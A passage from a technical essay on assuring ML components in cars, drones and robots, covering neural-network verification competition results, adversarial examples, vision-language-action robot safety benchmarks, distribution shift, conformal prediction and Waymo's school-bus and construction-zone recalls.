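| [0.9, 1.0] | [0, 0.1] | [0.8, 1.0] | [0.9, 1.1] | 0.1 |
| [1.0, 1.1] | [0, 0.1] | [0.9, 1.1] | [1.0, 1.2] | 0.1 |

Every possible input lies in one of the boxes, so *y* ≤ 0.3 everywhere, and the proof is complete.

The number of boxes grows too quickly as inputs are added. Halving the range of each of *n* inputs once makes 2ⁿ boxes, so two inputs give 4 boxes and five give 32. A thumbnail image with 3,072 input numbers gives a count with 925 digits.

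Good verification programs avoid most of this work. One way is to choose cuts carefully. In the example, halving *x₁* alone proves *y* ≤ 0.3 with two boxes, and the cuts in *x₂* contributed nothing. Tracking how the quantities depend on each other helps even more. If a program carries the expressions *x₁* − *x₂* and *x₁* + *x₂* through the network, instead of just their ranges, *x₁* cancels and the program gets the exact answer, 0.2, without any cuts. Linear bound propagation, which the leading programs use, is based on this idea.

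It works perfectly here because both ReLUs receive only positive numbers. When a ReLU's input can be either positive or negative, the program has to enclose its bent graph between straight lines, which loses precision. For example, if the input *z* ranges from −1 to 1, the upper line is (*z* + 1)/2, which gives 0.5 at *z* = 0, where the true value is 0. The program can remove this error by treating "*z* is negative" and "*z* is positive" as separate cases, but *m* such ReLUs produce up to 2ᵐ combinations. The work now grows exponentially with the number of these ReLUs instead of the number of inputs, which often makes it much smaller, but it can still be too much to compute.

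### From ACAS Xu to the 2026 competition

The standard test for these methods is a set of 45 small neural networks that replace the advice table of ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for larger drones. Each network has 300 neurons, five inputs that describe the two aircraft, and five outputs, one for each possible turn instruction. Because the inputs are physical quantities, engineers can write requirements directly, such as "if the other aircraft is close and straight ahead, do not advise staying on course".

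In 2017 Katz, Barrett and colleagues published Reluplex, a program that checked ten such properties. It treated each network as a set of linear equations with an either-or condition for every ReLU, and split those conditions into cases only when it had to. This was a considerable achievement, because three hundred neurons allow about 10⁹⁰ combinations of cases. However, the original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026).

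In the competition that Ladner and colleagues organised, three programs solved all 186 ACAS Xu cases within the limit of 116 seconds per case. They proved that the property held in 139 cases and refuted it in the other 47 by finding an input that breaks it. The winning program, α,β-CROWN, completed many of the proofs in about two seconds each.

The competition has grown since Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, reported eight teams and 16 main benchmarks. In 2026 there were 13 programs and 24 main benchmarks. The table gives the winner's results on eight of them:

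| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Cases | Proved | Refuted | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a simulated quadrotor | 275 | 6 | 80 | 68 | 12 | 100% |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 61.5% |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 45 | 0 | 36 | 80% |
| Indoor objects, moving camera | 0.5–7.4 million | 5,376 | 100 | 93 | 6 | 99% |
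| Photographs, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 80% |
| Photographs, 200 classes (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 139 | 38 | 88.5% |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 100% |

Overall, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 cases, or 94 percent. That figure overstates the field's progress, because nearly a third of the cases come from one benchmark of tiny text classifiers with 30 inputs. A simple program that Kaulen entered as a baseline solved 46 percent. However, the people who proposed the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks had removed the easiest cases.

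How hard a network is to verify depends on its internal operations as well as its size. The vision transformers are about a fiftieth the size of the TinyImageNet network but harder to verify, because their operations are more complicated than ReLUs. The traffic-sign networks, which round their internal numbers to plus or minus one to save power, are harder still. No program proved any of the 45 cases, and the winner found a misleading image in 36 of them, although the best of these networks recognises 96 percent of German signs under normal conditions.

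A proof is also only as reliable as the program that produced it. One entrant, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer cases, compared with the winner's 123. This result is hard to assess because the benchmark's proposers had removed almost every case with a known counterexample, so a faulty program could report 200 proofs without its errors being detected. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, while the winner gave one and another leading program gave 94. Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University built in two months, mostly with an AI coding assistant, came second with no recorded errors. The organisers want every program eventually to output its proof in a form that a separate checker can inspect, which an engineer would also need when relying on such a proof in a safety case.

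A network proved to have a few properties may still lack others. The 2026 competition added 50 cases that test the ACAS Xu networks for monotonicity, which normally means that an output only moves one way as an input increases. Four programs showed that the property fails in all 50. The organisers had not yet published a description of these cases, so it is unclear how much the failures would matter in flight.

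### How far verification is from a car's camera

In 2025 the National Academies judged that verification methods were "orders of magnitude behind" current perception models. They noted that researchers tested the methods on small image collections such as CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, and that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of splits. They also saw memory as an obstacle for the largest networks, such as VGG-16.

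The 2026 results weaken only the last of these points, and the National Academies' judgement still holds for perception. The winner proved all 18 cases for VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters and takes photographs of ordinary size. But 18 cases are few, some of them allow changes to only a handful of pixels, and the design dates from 2014. Most of the other image benchmarks still use the same small collections. The one object detector in the main competition is a cut-down version of YOLOv2, a 2010s design. Its images are 52 pixels wide and give it 8,112 input numbers, compared with about 6 million from a two-megapixel car camera. Only one benchmark approaches that size, a Collins Aerospace network with 1.2 million inputs, and the programs refuted all six of its cases rather than proving any.

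The proofs also cover only a narrow range of changes. In the moving-camera benchmark, the programs proved that a network keeps recognising an object when the camera shifts by amounts such as a hundredth of a millimetre. A robot's camera shakes by more than that whenever the robot moves. The National Academies add that in most applications, changes in conditions such as the weather matter more than small pixel changes, and often cannot be described as simple image perturbations.

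One approach brings the proof closer to the requirement engineers care about by adding a second network, the generator, which learns to draw realistic images from a few numbers. In one competition benchmark, those numbers are the distance to the car in front and four values that control the rest of the scene. The image goes into a network that estimates the distance. Engineers can then state the requirement in physical terms: the estimate must match the distance used to draw the image. Having only five inputs also makes the proof manageable. The winner solved 20 of the 21 cases, proving that the requirement held in 8 and failed in 12.

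Proving the detector correct on images from a generator is the most promising way around the missing definition, since the generator supplies a description of what a car at 20 metres looks like. But the proof covers only images that the generator can draw, so it excludes a car towing a boat if the generator never learned to draw one. Engineers still need to know whether the training images were complete, but now for the generator instead of the detector.

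### Adversarial examples and why defences fail

Adversarial examples, the inputs that break the robustness property, exist because many tiny changes can add up. Suppose part of a network computes a score by multiplying each of 3,072 pixel values by a weight of plus or minus 0.01 and adding the results. Random changes of ±2/255 to the pixels mostly cancel out and shift the score by about 0.004. An attacker who knows the weights can make every change push the score the same way, shifting it by 0.24, about 55 times as much. The ratio is the square root of the number of inputs, so larger images give the attacker a greater advantage. This gap also explains why a network can pass thousands of tests with random noise and still be easy to fool.

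Real networks are more complex than simple sums, but an attacker can still calculate which small change to each pixel would raise the error most, make that change, and repeat. If a pixel has changed by more than *ε* in total, the attacker moves it back to that limit. This method, projected gradient descent, is the standard attack.

Developers have proposed many defences, and later attacks have broken a large share of them. The usual weakness is in how developers test them. If a known attack fails against the new network, the developer cannot tell from that test whether the bad inputs are gone or the attack can no longer find them. Many defences only disrupted the calculation that the attack relies on, so an attacker who knew about the defence could search for bad inputs another way.

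The designers of one benchmark in the 2026 competition planted counterexamples that are hard to find with projected gradient descent, the standard attack. Kaulen's simple baseline, which relies on that attack, found none, while the winner found 45. A developer who had used only projected gradient descent would have seen no sign of a problem. The cases are artificial, so they do not show how common hidden counterexamples are in practice.

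Proof avoids this contest, because a proved image is safe from every attack within *ε*, including attacks nobody has invented. Kaulen used "certified training", which adjusts a network during training to make it easier to prove robust, on six image classifiers that he describes as state of the art. He then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each:

| Images, largest change | Network | Correct without changes | Proved correct under any change | No answer in 1,000 seconds |
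|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

The highest proved accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of thumbnail-sized images in ten classes, is 66 percent when the permitted changes are too small to see. It drops to about 35 percent when the permitted change is four times larger. Certified training also lowers accuracy on unaltered images, which networks trained only for accuracy classify correctly well over 90 percent of the time.

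Proved accuracy is a lower limit, since a network may be robust on some images where the program ran out of time. The true figure lies between 66.0 and 72.6 percent for the first network in the table, and between 60.3 and 74.6 percent for the wide version. The wide network may therefore be more robust, but the results don't show whether it is, even though the program spent up to 1,000 seconds on each image. Across all six networks, it spent about 830 hours on cases it never resolved.

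If a network changes its answer when an image barely changes, engineers have little reason to trust its answers on images they have not tested. The problem matters more when someone is trying to fool the vehicle, but an attacker has to get the right pixel values into the camera image, and most drones and robots have no such attacker.

### Robots driven by vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model is a network that turns camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bottle in the rack", directly into robot movements. Developers usually rank these models by how often they complete a task, so a robot that slams the bottle into the shelf on its way to the rack scores the same as one that places it gently.

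In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured what happens during a task. They ran 24 models in two existing simulators, one with tabletop tasks and one with kitchens, and applied eight kinds of limits. For example, contact force had to stay below 200 newtons, bystander objects could move at most 5 millimetres, and a carried object could tilt at most 15 degrees. Limits applied only where they made sense, so a bottle could tilt on its way into a wine rack.

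Unlike "detect every pedestrian", these requirements are easy to write exactly, because the simulator reports every force and position. Fan and colleagues use signal temporal logic, a notation for conditions on quantities that change over time. For the contact limit, the safety margin of a run is

*ρ* = min over *t* of (200 − *F*(*t*))

where *F*(*t*) is the force at time *t*. A run that peaks at 201 newtons has a margin of −1, and one that peaks at 500 has a margin of −300. Dividing the shortfall by 200 and capping the result at 1 gives a severity of 0.005 for the first and 1 for the second, so a light bump does not count the same as a crash.

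Fifteen of the 18 models in the tabletop tests completed more than 90 percent of their tasks, but between 18 and 28 percent of their runs broke at least one limit. In the kitchen tests, which included nine models, between 38 and 56 percent of the successful runs broke at least one limit. At those rates, a robot that completed 20 kitchen tasks a day would break a limit in 8 to 11 of them. More skilled models were not always safer. GR00T-N1.7's completion rate on the tabletop tasks was 24.8 percentage points higher than that of the older OpenVLA-7B, but 72.0 percent of its runs were safe, compared with 77.4 percent for OpenVLA-7B.

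These figures measure careless handling more than danger to people, because pushing a salt shaker 6 millimetres counts as unsafe and the simulated rooms contained no people. Fan and colleagues borrowed the 200-newton limit from ISO/TS 15066 as a rough stand-in and do not claim that meeting it would certify a robot. They also found unsafe successes in a small trial on a real arm, so the problem is not just a product of the simulators.

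Training can reduce the violations without eliminating them. Fan and colleagues used their safety labels to train one model, π₀.₅, to prefer safe runs to unsafe ones. On one set of tasks, this cut its share of unsafe runs from 15.0 to 9.2 percent.

Safety evaluation of vision-language-action models is recent. Fan and colleagues describe two efforts from 2025. SafeVLA trained models with a penalty for unsafe behaviour in a purpose-built environment, and VLA-Arena included five sets of safety tasks among its 170. Larger efforts followed. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) covers 13 categories of hazard, including misleading instructions and poor visibility, in 66 basic scenarios. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) tested eight vision-language-action models and two related ones. It found that training on more varied examples made movements safer, but poor movement planning and misunderstood instructions still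 limited task success. Even so, the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) concludes that safety benchmarks have not kept up with what the models can do.

Limits on force and tilt also miss hazards that depend on what the objects are. Pouring water into a glass and pouring it over a power strip can require the same movement and forces. *HazardArena* (2026) tests models on pairs of scenes that have the same layout and need the same movements, but the action is safe in only one. A good model should act in the safe scene and refuse in the other. Writing a general rule for when to refuse runs into the semantic gap again, because the rule would have to cover every harmful combination of objects in a home.

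Nobody can prove that a model will respect even the simple limits. OpenVLA-7B has about seven billion parameters, roughly 50 times as many as VGG-16, and a proof would have to cover hundreds of steps in which each movement changes the next image. The National Academies consider it infeasible to scale existing verification methods to foundation models, the large general-purpose networks that these robot models build on.

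### Which class each network falls into

Proving how small controllers behave is an engineering problem for cars, drones and robots. Their inputs are a few physical quantities, so engineers can write the requirements, and current programs can check them in seconds or minutes. The networks for ACAS Xu and the simulated quadrotor are the clearest examples. The proof still depends on a correct model of how the vehicle moves, which engineers can test by measurement.

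Computing resources are the main obstacle to proving that a mid-sized image network, with up to a few million parameters, is robust to small pixel changes. Such networks can read signs for a car, guide a drone's landing or recognise objects for a robot. The method is known, but the computing time can grow exponentially, and current programs cannot handle some network designs at all. A developer can reduce the computing time by training the network so that its robustness is easier to prove, if the application can tolerate the loss of accuracy.

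Verifying large perception models is an unsolved problem for cars on open streets, drones that must recognise people below them, and robots in homes. More computing power would not be enough, because nobody can state in terms of the image what the network has to get right. Verifying vision-language-action models is unsolved for the same reason and because of their size. A project that uses either kind of model has to assure safety another way, such as by enclosing the network in a simpler monitor that engineers can check, or by keeping people out of the robot's reach.

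## Unfamiliar and rare situations

A network may be reliable on scenes that resemble its training data even if nobody can prove it correct. But a car, drone or robot will eventually encounter a scene that does not resemble that data. This difference between the training data and the data a component encounters in use is a distribution shift. Engineers can try to detect a shift when it happens, or to find and fix enough unusual cases in advance that few remain.

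### Three kinds of distribution shift

The three shifts that Alexander and colleagues listed for a hospital scanner also happen on roads. Let *x* be a camera image and *y* the correct answer to a question about it, such as whether a person is about to step into the road.

Covariate shift changes *P*(*x*), the mix of images, but not the correct answer for each image. When a car trained in Phoenix moves to a snowy city, its cameras record white roads and people in thick hoods. The correct label for a person in a hood is still "person", but the network was trained on few such images.

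Prior-probability shift changes *P*(*y*), which is how often each answer is correct. Suppose that 1 in 100 people standing at the kerb steps into the road. Of those who do, 80 percent lean forward first, and so do 10 percent of those who stay put. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a leaning person steps out is

0.01 × 0.8 / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.1) ≈ 7%

Outside a stadium after a match, 1 in 10 pedestrians might step into the road. A pedestrian who leans toward the road then has a 47 percent chance of stepping out, and a car that still assumes 7 percent will brake too late.

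Concept shift is a change in *P*(*y* | *x*), so the same image calls for a different answer. According to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*, all 50 American states require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In Britain, drivers may slowly pass a stationary school bus. A car trained only on British driving could therefore recognise a stopped American school bus correctly and still drive past it.

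Some of these shifts are easier to detect than others. Snow is visible in the images, so a program can detect it by comparing new images with the training set. A change in how often people step out may alter the mix of the network's outputs. A change in the law doesn't affect the images, so comparing inputs can't reveal it, and somebody has to check whether the network's answers are still correct.

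### How a detector flags unfamiliar input

An out-of-distribution detector scores how unusual each input is and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The simplest detectors use the network's own confidence. A classifier divides 100 percent among its labels, and a low top percentage suggests an unfamiliar object. But a classifier with no label for a kangaroo must still divide the 100 percent among the labels it has, and it may give 97 percent to "dog".

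Other detectors measure distance. Inside the network, each image becomes a list of numbers *z*. Engineers calculate the average *μ* and the spread *Σ* of these lists over the training images, and score a new image by

*D*² = (*z* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*)

For a single number, this measure is the squared distance from the average, in standard deviations. If training images of pedestrians produce an average value of 5 with a standard deviation of 1, an image that produces a 9 is four standard deviations away and should probably trigger an alarm.

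An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then rebuilds it. Developers train it only on normal data, so it rebuilds unfamiliar data badly, and they use the size of the error as a score for how unfamiliar the input is.

Every detector has to trade missed cases against false alarms, and when unfamiliar scenes are rare, most alarms can be false. Suppose that 1 scene in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and that a detector catches 95 percent of these but also flags 1 percent of ordinary scenes. In a million scenes, it raises 95 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones. A car that stopped for every alarm would make more than 100 needless stops for each useful one, which would itself be dangerous.

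Unstable output can also be a warning sign. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. According to the National Academies, the car's perception system kept switching between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "unknown object", which delayed the braking.

In *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety*, Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues (2025) tested whether unstable decisions by a drone's software predict danger. They simulated about 5,000 flights with PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, and used a search algorithm to create flights that would challenge its obstacle avoidance. In difficult spots, the software sometimes sent the drone a series of contradictory waypoints. The researchers used an autoencoder trained on normal waypoints to look for these.

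It caught 84 to 93 percent of erratic decisions, and 90 to 95 percent of its alarms for them were correct. It was worse at predicting unsafe flight, where it caught at most 87 percent of cases and at most 74 percent of its alarms were correct. Its warnings came on average about 46 seconds before the drone was within a metre of an obstacle.

Depending on the dataset, 11 to 36 percent of unsafe states came without any significant sign of uncertainty, as the drone flew steadily towards danger. Between 26 and 50 percent of erratic decisions did no harm. The flights were simulated and deliberately difficult, so these rates do not describe ordinary deliveries. They do show that "unusual" and "dangerous" are different properties, so a detector of one can miss the other.

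### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

Conformal prediction attaches a margin of error to a network's answer, with a mathematical guarantee. Suppose that a network *f* estimates the distance to the car in front. Engineers take these steps:

1. Set aside *n* labelled images that played no part in training.
2. Calculate the error on each one, *sᵢ* = |*yᵢ* − *f*(*xᵢ*)|.
3. Choose an acceptable miss rate *α*, sort the errors, and take the one in position ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉, counting from the smallest. Call it *q*.
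4. For each new image, report the range *f*(*x*) ± *q*.

With 99 images and *α* = 0.1, *q* is the 90th smallest error. If that is 2 metres and the network estimates 20 metres, the reported range is 18 to 22 metres. The coverage guarantee is

*P*(|*y* − *f*(*x*)| ≤ *q*) ≥ 1 − *α*

so the range contains the true distance at least 90 percent of the time. The reason is simple. If the new image comes from the same source as the 99 others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, and in 90 of those places it is no larger than *q*. The guarantee holds for any network, even a bad one, although a bad network gets a very wide range.

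The guarantee can fail when new cases don't come from the same source as the calibration data. Suppose engineers calibrate the network on dry days, when its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.2 metres, and heavy rain doubles the standard deviation to 2.4 metres. The 2-metre margin then covers only about 59 percent of cases. The car keeps reporting ranges of the same width because the calculation doesn't detect that they have become unreliable.

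Engineers can correct for covariate shift by giving more weight to the calibration images that resemble current conditions. If a tenth of the calibration images show rain and the car now drives in rain half the time, the rainy images get more weight. This method can't correct for conditions that are missing from the calibration set, such as snow if none of the images show it.

Even without a shift, the guarantee holds only on average across all situations. A network whose range was right in 91 percent of ordinary scenes and always wrong in the rarest 1 percent would still meet the 90 percent target. Strict targets also require a lot of data. To promise a miss rate of one in a million, engineers need at least 999,999 labelled examples, and with exactly that many, the margin equals the largest error among them.

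### From a controlled scanner to an open street

In 2018, Alexander and colleagues considered it a nearly solved problem to compare inputs with training data in a hospital that accepts images only from approved scanners. They wanted incoming images to be statistically indistinguishable, individually and as a group, from the images used in development.

Later experience with medical systems shows that their accuracy depends heavily on which scanners are used. The National Academies cite studies in which models trained on images from particular MRI scanners lost accuracy on images from other machines. Systems for diagnosing pneumonia and eye disease also performed poorly at other hospitals, because patients, procedures and equipment differed slightly.

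A street is an "open world", meaning that objects and events keep appearing that no training set includes. The 2018 criterion is hard to apply there. Given enough images, a statistical test will find some difference between any two weeks of driving, such as fallen leaves or a newly popular car model. Most of these differences are harmless, and the test does not show which ones matter. It can also miss a single strange scene, which barely changes the week's statistics. The National Academies consider it challenging for any approach to predict traffic in rain or snow, near construction sites and around large events.

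Small changes in the environment can have large effects on learned behaviour. The National Academies describe a racing drone that learned by trial and error and beat the Swiss champion by half a second. When the organisers changed the track slightly, the human champions won easily. The drone's cameras and motors worked as well as before, but its skill was specific to the original track.

### Does fixing rare failures ever finish?

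If engineers can't reliably detect unfamiliar situations, they can try to make fewer situations unfamiliar. They collect failure reports from a fleet and fix the problems, so fewer remain. Whether this process converges depends on how the remaining problems are distributed.

Suppose that a car can meet a million types of situation, and that the frequency of each type is proportional to 1/rank. The second most common type is half as frequent as the most common, and the thousandth is a thousandth as frequent. (The numbers are illustrative.) If engineers fix the *k* most common types out of *N*, the share of encounters left uncovered is

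1 − *H*(*k*)/*H*(*N*), where *H*(*k*) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*k* ≈ ln *k* + 0.577

The table compares this heavy tail with a much thinner one, in which frequency is proportional to 1/rank².

| Types fixed | Uncovered, heavy tail | Uncovered, thin tail |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 48% | 0.06% |
| 10,000 | 32% | 0.006% |
| 100,000 | 16% | 0.0005% |

Each tenfold increase in work removes at least nine tenths of what was left if the tail is thin, but a constant 16 percentage points if it is heavy. With the heavy tail, engineers have to fix 90,000 more types to get from 32 to 16 percent.

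There could be a million types of situation because ordinary things can combine in so many ways. With 50 familiar elements of a street scene, such as a cyclist, a cone, a police car, rain and a stopped bus, there are 1,225 ways to choose two and about 2.1 million ways to choose five.

Finding the rare types is easier than fixing them. In the heavy-tailed example, after a million random encounters, about 15 percent of new encounters would still be of a type the fleet had never seen. That share would fall to 2.6 percent after 10 million encounters and to less than 1 in 100,000 after 100 million. At one encounter per mile, a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week would reach 100 million encounters in about six months. But if engineers fixed 20 types every working day, they would need two years to fix 10,000 types and 200 years to fix all one million.

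No real fleet has a list of all the types, so its operator has to estimate how much is missing. Good–Turing estimation, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed in wartime codebreaking, does this with a short formula. The chance that the next encounter is of a type never seen before is roughly

*P*(new) ≈ *N*₁/*n*

where *n* is the number of encounters so far and *N*₁ is the number of types seen exactly once. If a fleet has logged 10,000 unusual encounters and 300 types appear only once in the log, about 3 percent of future encounters will be new. To see why, take any one encounter out of the log and ask if it would have been new. It would have been if its type appears nowhere else, and that is true of 300 of the 10,000.

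The estimate assumes that the fleet keeps driving in the same conditions, so a log from Phoenix is of little use for predicting how often new situations will come up in London. It also depends on how finely engineers divide situations into types. If they count "child near a bus" and "child near a bus in rain" separately, more types appear only once and the estimate rises. The estimate also doesn't predict how many of the new situations will be dangerous.

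### Whether data and scale are enough

Developers of self-driving cars can argue that no earlier industry had so much data. Tesla collects clips of unusual events from its customers' cars. Mobileye, which supplies cameras and chips to many carmakers, gathers road data from their vehicles. An event that a person might see once in a lifetime can occur every week in a large fleet. Engineers can then simulate many versions of a single near miss, such as with a faster car, a lower sun or a shorter child.

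The argument depends most on how well networks generalise. Hand-written rules may need a separate fix for each type of situation, but one round of training can improve a network's behaviour in thousands of types of situation at once. Wayve, a British developer, relies heavily on this idea. It trains a single network to drive from sensor data and expects broad experience to carry over to scenes that nobody planned for. A car also doesn't need to recognise everything. It can brake for a sofa on the road without having a label for sofas, so most encounters its training didn't cover end harmlessly. The best evidence for this view is that Waymo's large reduction in injury crashes stayed stable while its software kept changing and its service area grew.

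Critics doubt that the reduction will extend to the rarest and worst events. Philip Koopman, who wrote the 2020 deployment paper with Wagner, has long argued that there are so many kinds of rare surprise that a developer who fixes those seen so far will meet almost as many new ones in the next million miles. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University and a former adviser to NHTSA, argues that neural networks match patterns and lack the reasoning that people use when no pattern fits. She thinks more data gives a network more patterns but no judgement. The racing drone that failed on a slightly different track fits this argument, although its system was much smaller than a robotaxi's and had far narrower training.

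The two sides mainly disagree about how far a fix carries over to related situations and whether it lasts. Companies rarely publish evidence on either point. Waymo's recalls are an exception, because US law requires a manufacturer to explain its defects and remedies to the regulator.

### The school buses

NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October 2025 (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025) after media reports that a Waymo in Atlanta had driven around a bus while students were getting off. The agency reasoned that similar incidents had probably happened before, because the fleet drove about 2 million miles a week, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta* (2025). Atlanta's public schools had reported six cases since May.

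Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software had a rule against blocking priority vehicles, such as public and school buses. The rule had caused no such trouble until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts other road users' behavior. After that, a car stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to clear the road.

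Although the streets had not changed, the update had in effect created a distribution shift inside the car, because an old rule was now receiving predictions unlike its previous inputs.

The first event Waymo traced to this fault happened on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour and then passed the bus. Engineers found the cause in October while investigating an increase in such events. Waymo's wording implies that some of these events had happened earlier, and any in Atlanta before the August release must have had another cause.

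Waymo installed a correction across its fleet between 5 and 17 November. In a letter to the company on 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (Austin ISD, 2025), the Austin school district counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. Five came after Waymo said in a letter of 5 November that updates were in place. In one, a car passed a school bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. Some of the five cars may not yet have received the update. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving during the hours when school buses run.

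Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, said in KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) that software updates had improved performance around school buses "to a level better than human drivers". Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December, which consisted of a software change it had already made. The company knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

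The violations continued, and by mid-January the Austin count had reached 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reconstructs one case from 12 January in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Its software sent a question to remote assistance about whether this was a school bus with active signals. A person in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus. As far as NTSB's preliminary account shows, the August fault played no part in this case, so the same violation could still happen in another way after that fault was corrected.

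On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, its procedure for checking whether a recall worked. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, by which time Waymo had finished installing the correction. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

The total must be well above the 25 cases from Austin and Atlanta that news reports usually cite. At least 20 of those cases happened before 17 November 2025, so if NHTSA counted them all and most of the incidents in its count happened after that date, its total is more than 40.

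Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. If violations had continued at even one per school week, such a long gap would be very unlikely by chance, so its cars probably commit fewer violations now. But a violation leads to a citation only if a camera or an officer records it and an authority pursues it. NHTSA has not yet published a finding.

### Flooded roads and closed freeways

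Waymo's next recall involved a hazard that its software had detected. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company describes an empty car that came to a flooded stretch of a 40-mile-per-hour road on 20 April 2026. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove into it. An out-of-distribution detector would not have helped, because the software had already detected the hazard but lacked a suitable response.

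As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed the operational design domain of all 3,791 affected vehicles the same day, to keep them away from places and times with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. In May the company paused service in Georgia and Texas because robotaxis were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026).

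As in the school-bus case, Waymo's freeway failures recurred after a correction. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), one Waymo on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, and on 8 June it decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. It attributed the incidents to software that sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. By 29 June, every driverless car had new software.

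On 5 November three Waymos entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to get past California Highway Patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, as KPBS's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways until the company shows that it has corrected the problem. The department called the cars an "imminent hazard" because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. Waymo said that there were no injuries or collisions on Route 101. It also restricted freeway driving in its other cities.

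The 16 entries into construction zones happened on only four days, in groups of one, five, seven and three. Because every car in a fleet runs the same software, all of them may misread the same row of cones until someone intervenes, whereas a human driver who misreads the cones makes an individual mistake. The advantage of shared software is that one correction reaches thousands of cars within two weeks.

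Together, the recalls support critics more than developers on whether fixes last. Stopped buses and roadworks are common, and a fleet of this size has met them thousands of times. The software failed to choose well between two reasonable aims, such as staying put for a bus and keeping out of its way. More examples of buses would not obviously have helped, and an improvement in one part of the software had caused the fault. But the recalls record only failures and omit the problems that Waymo fixed once and never saw again. They are also compatible with a very good injury record, since neither the school-bus recall nor the reported freeway incidents involved an injury.

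### A robot in the home

Household robots face the same shifts with far less data. The National Academies describe robots that feed people who need help eating. Older ones could handle one type of food, while newer ones adapt to different foods and to the person's feedback.

Suppose such a robot has learned to offer grapes, and the person then has a stroke and can no longer swallow them safely. The grape and the open mouth look the same, but the right action has changed. No camera can detect this concept shift, so a carer has to tell the robot.

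Rare events also take much longer to appear. At 180 mouthfuls a day, a one-in-a-million event would happen in one home about once in 15 years. Across a thousand homes, one would happen every five or six days, so a manufacturer that pools its data can find such events. But many of the fixes would apply only to one person's illness or one family's kitchen.

### Which class these problems fall into

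Detecting a shift in a system's inputs is an engineering problem when somebody controls those inputs, as with warehouse robots that have fixed lighting and known stock, drones on a surveyed route over open land, and cars that drive on a closed site.

Finding and fixing the more common failures of cars on public roads takes a large fleet, a simulator and years of work, so a company with a few dozen cars can't do it alone. Makers of delivery drones and household robots can't either, because most have smaller fleets and would have to pool data from very different places.

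Engineers cannot yet ensure that cars on open streets, drones flying close to obstacles in unfamiliar places, or robots in homes will recognise every dangerous situation that is new to them, or respond safely when they don't. Conformal prediction loses its guarantee in these situations, and detectors miss cases in which the machine behaves wrongly but steadily. Nobody has shown that rare situations are few enough for engineers to catch up by fixing failures as they find them.

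## Safety monitors around components that cannot be proved safe

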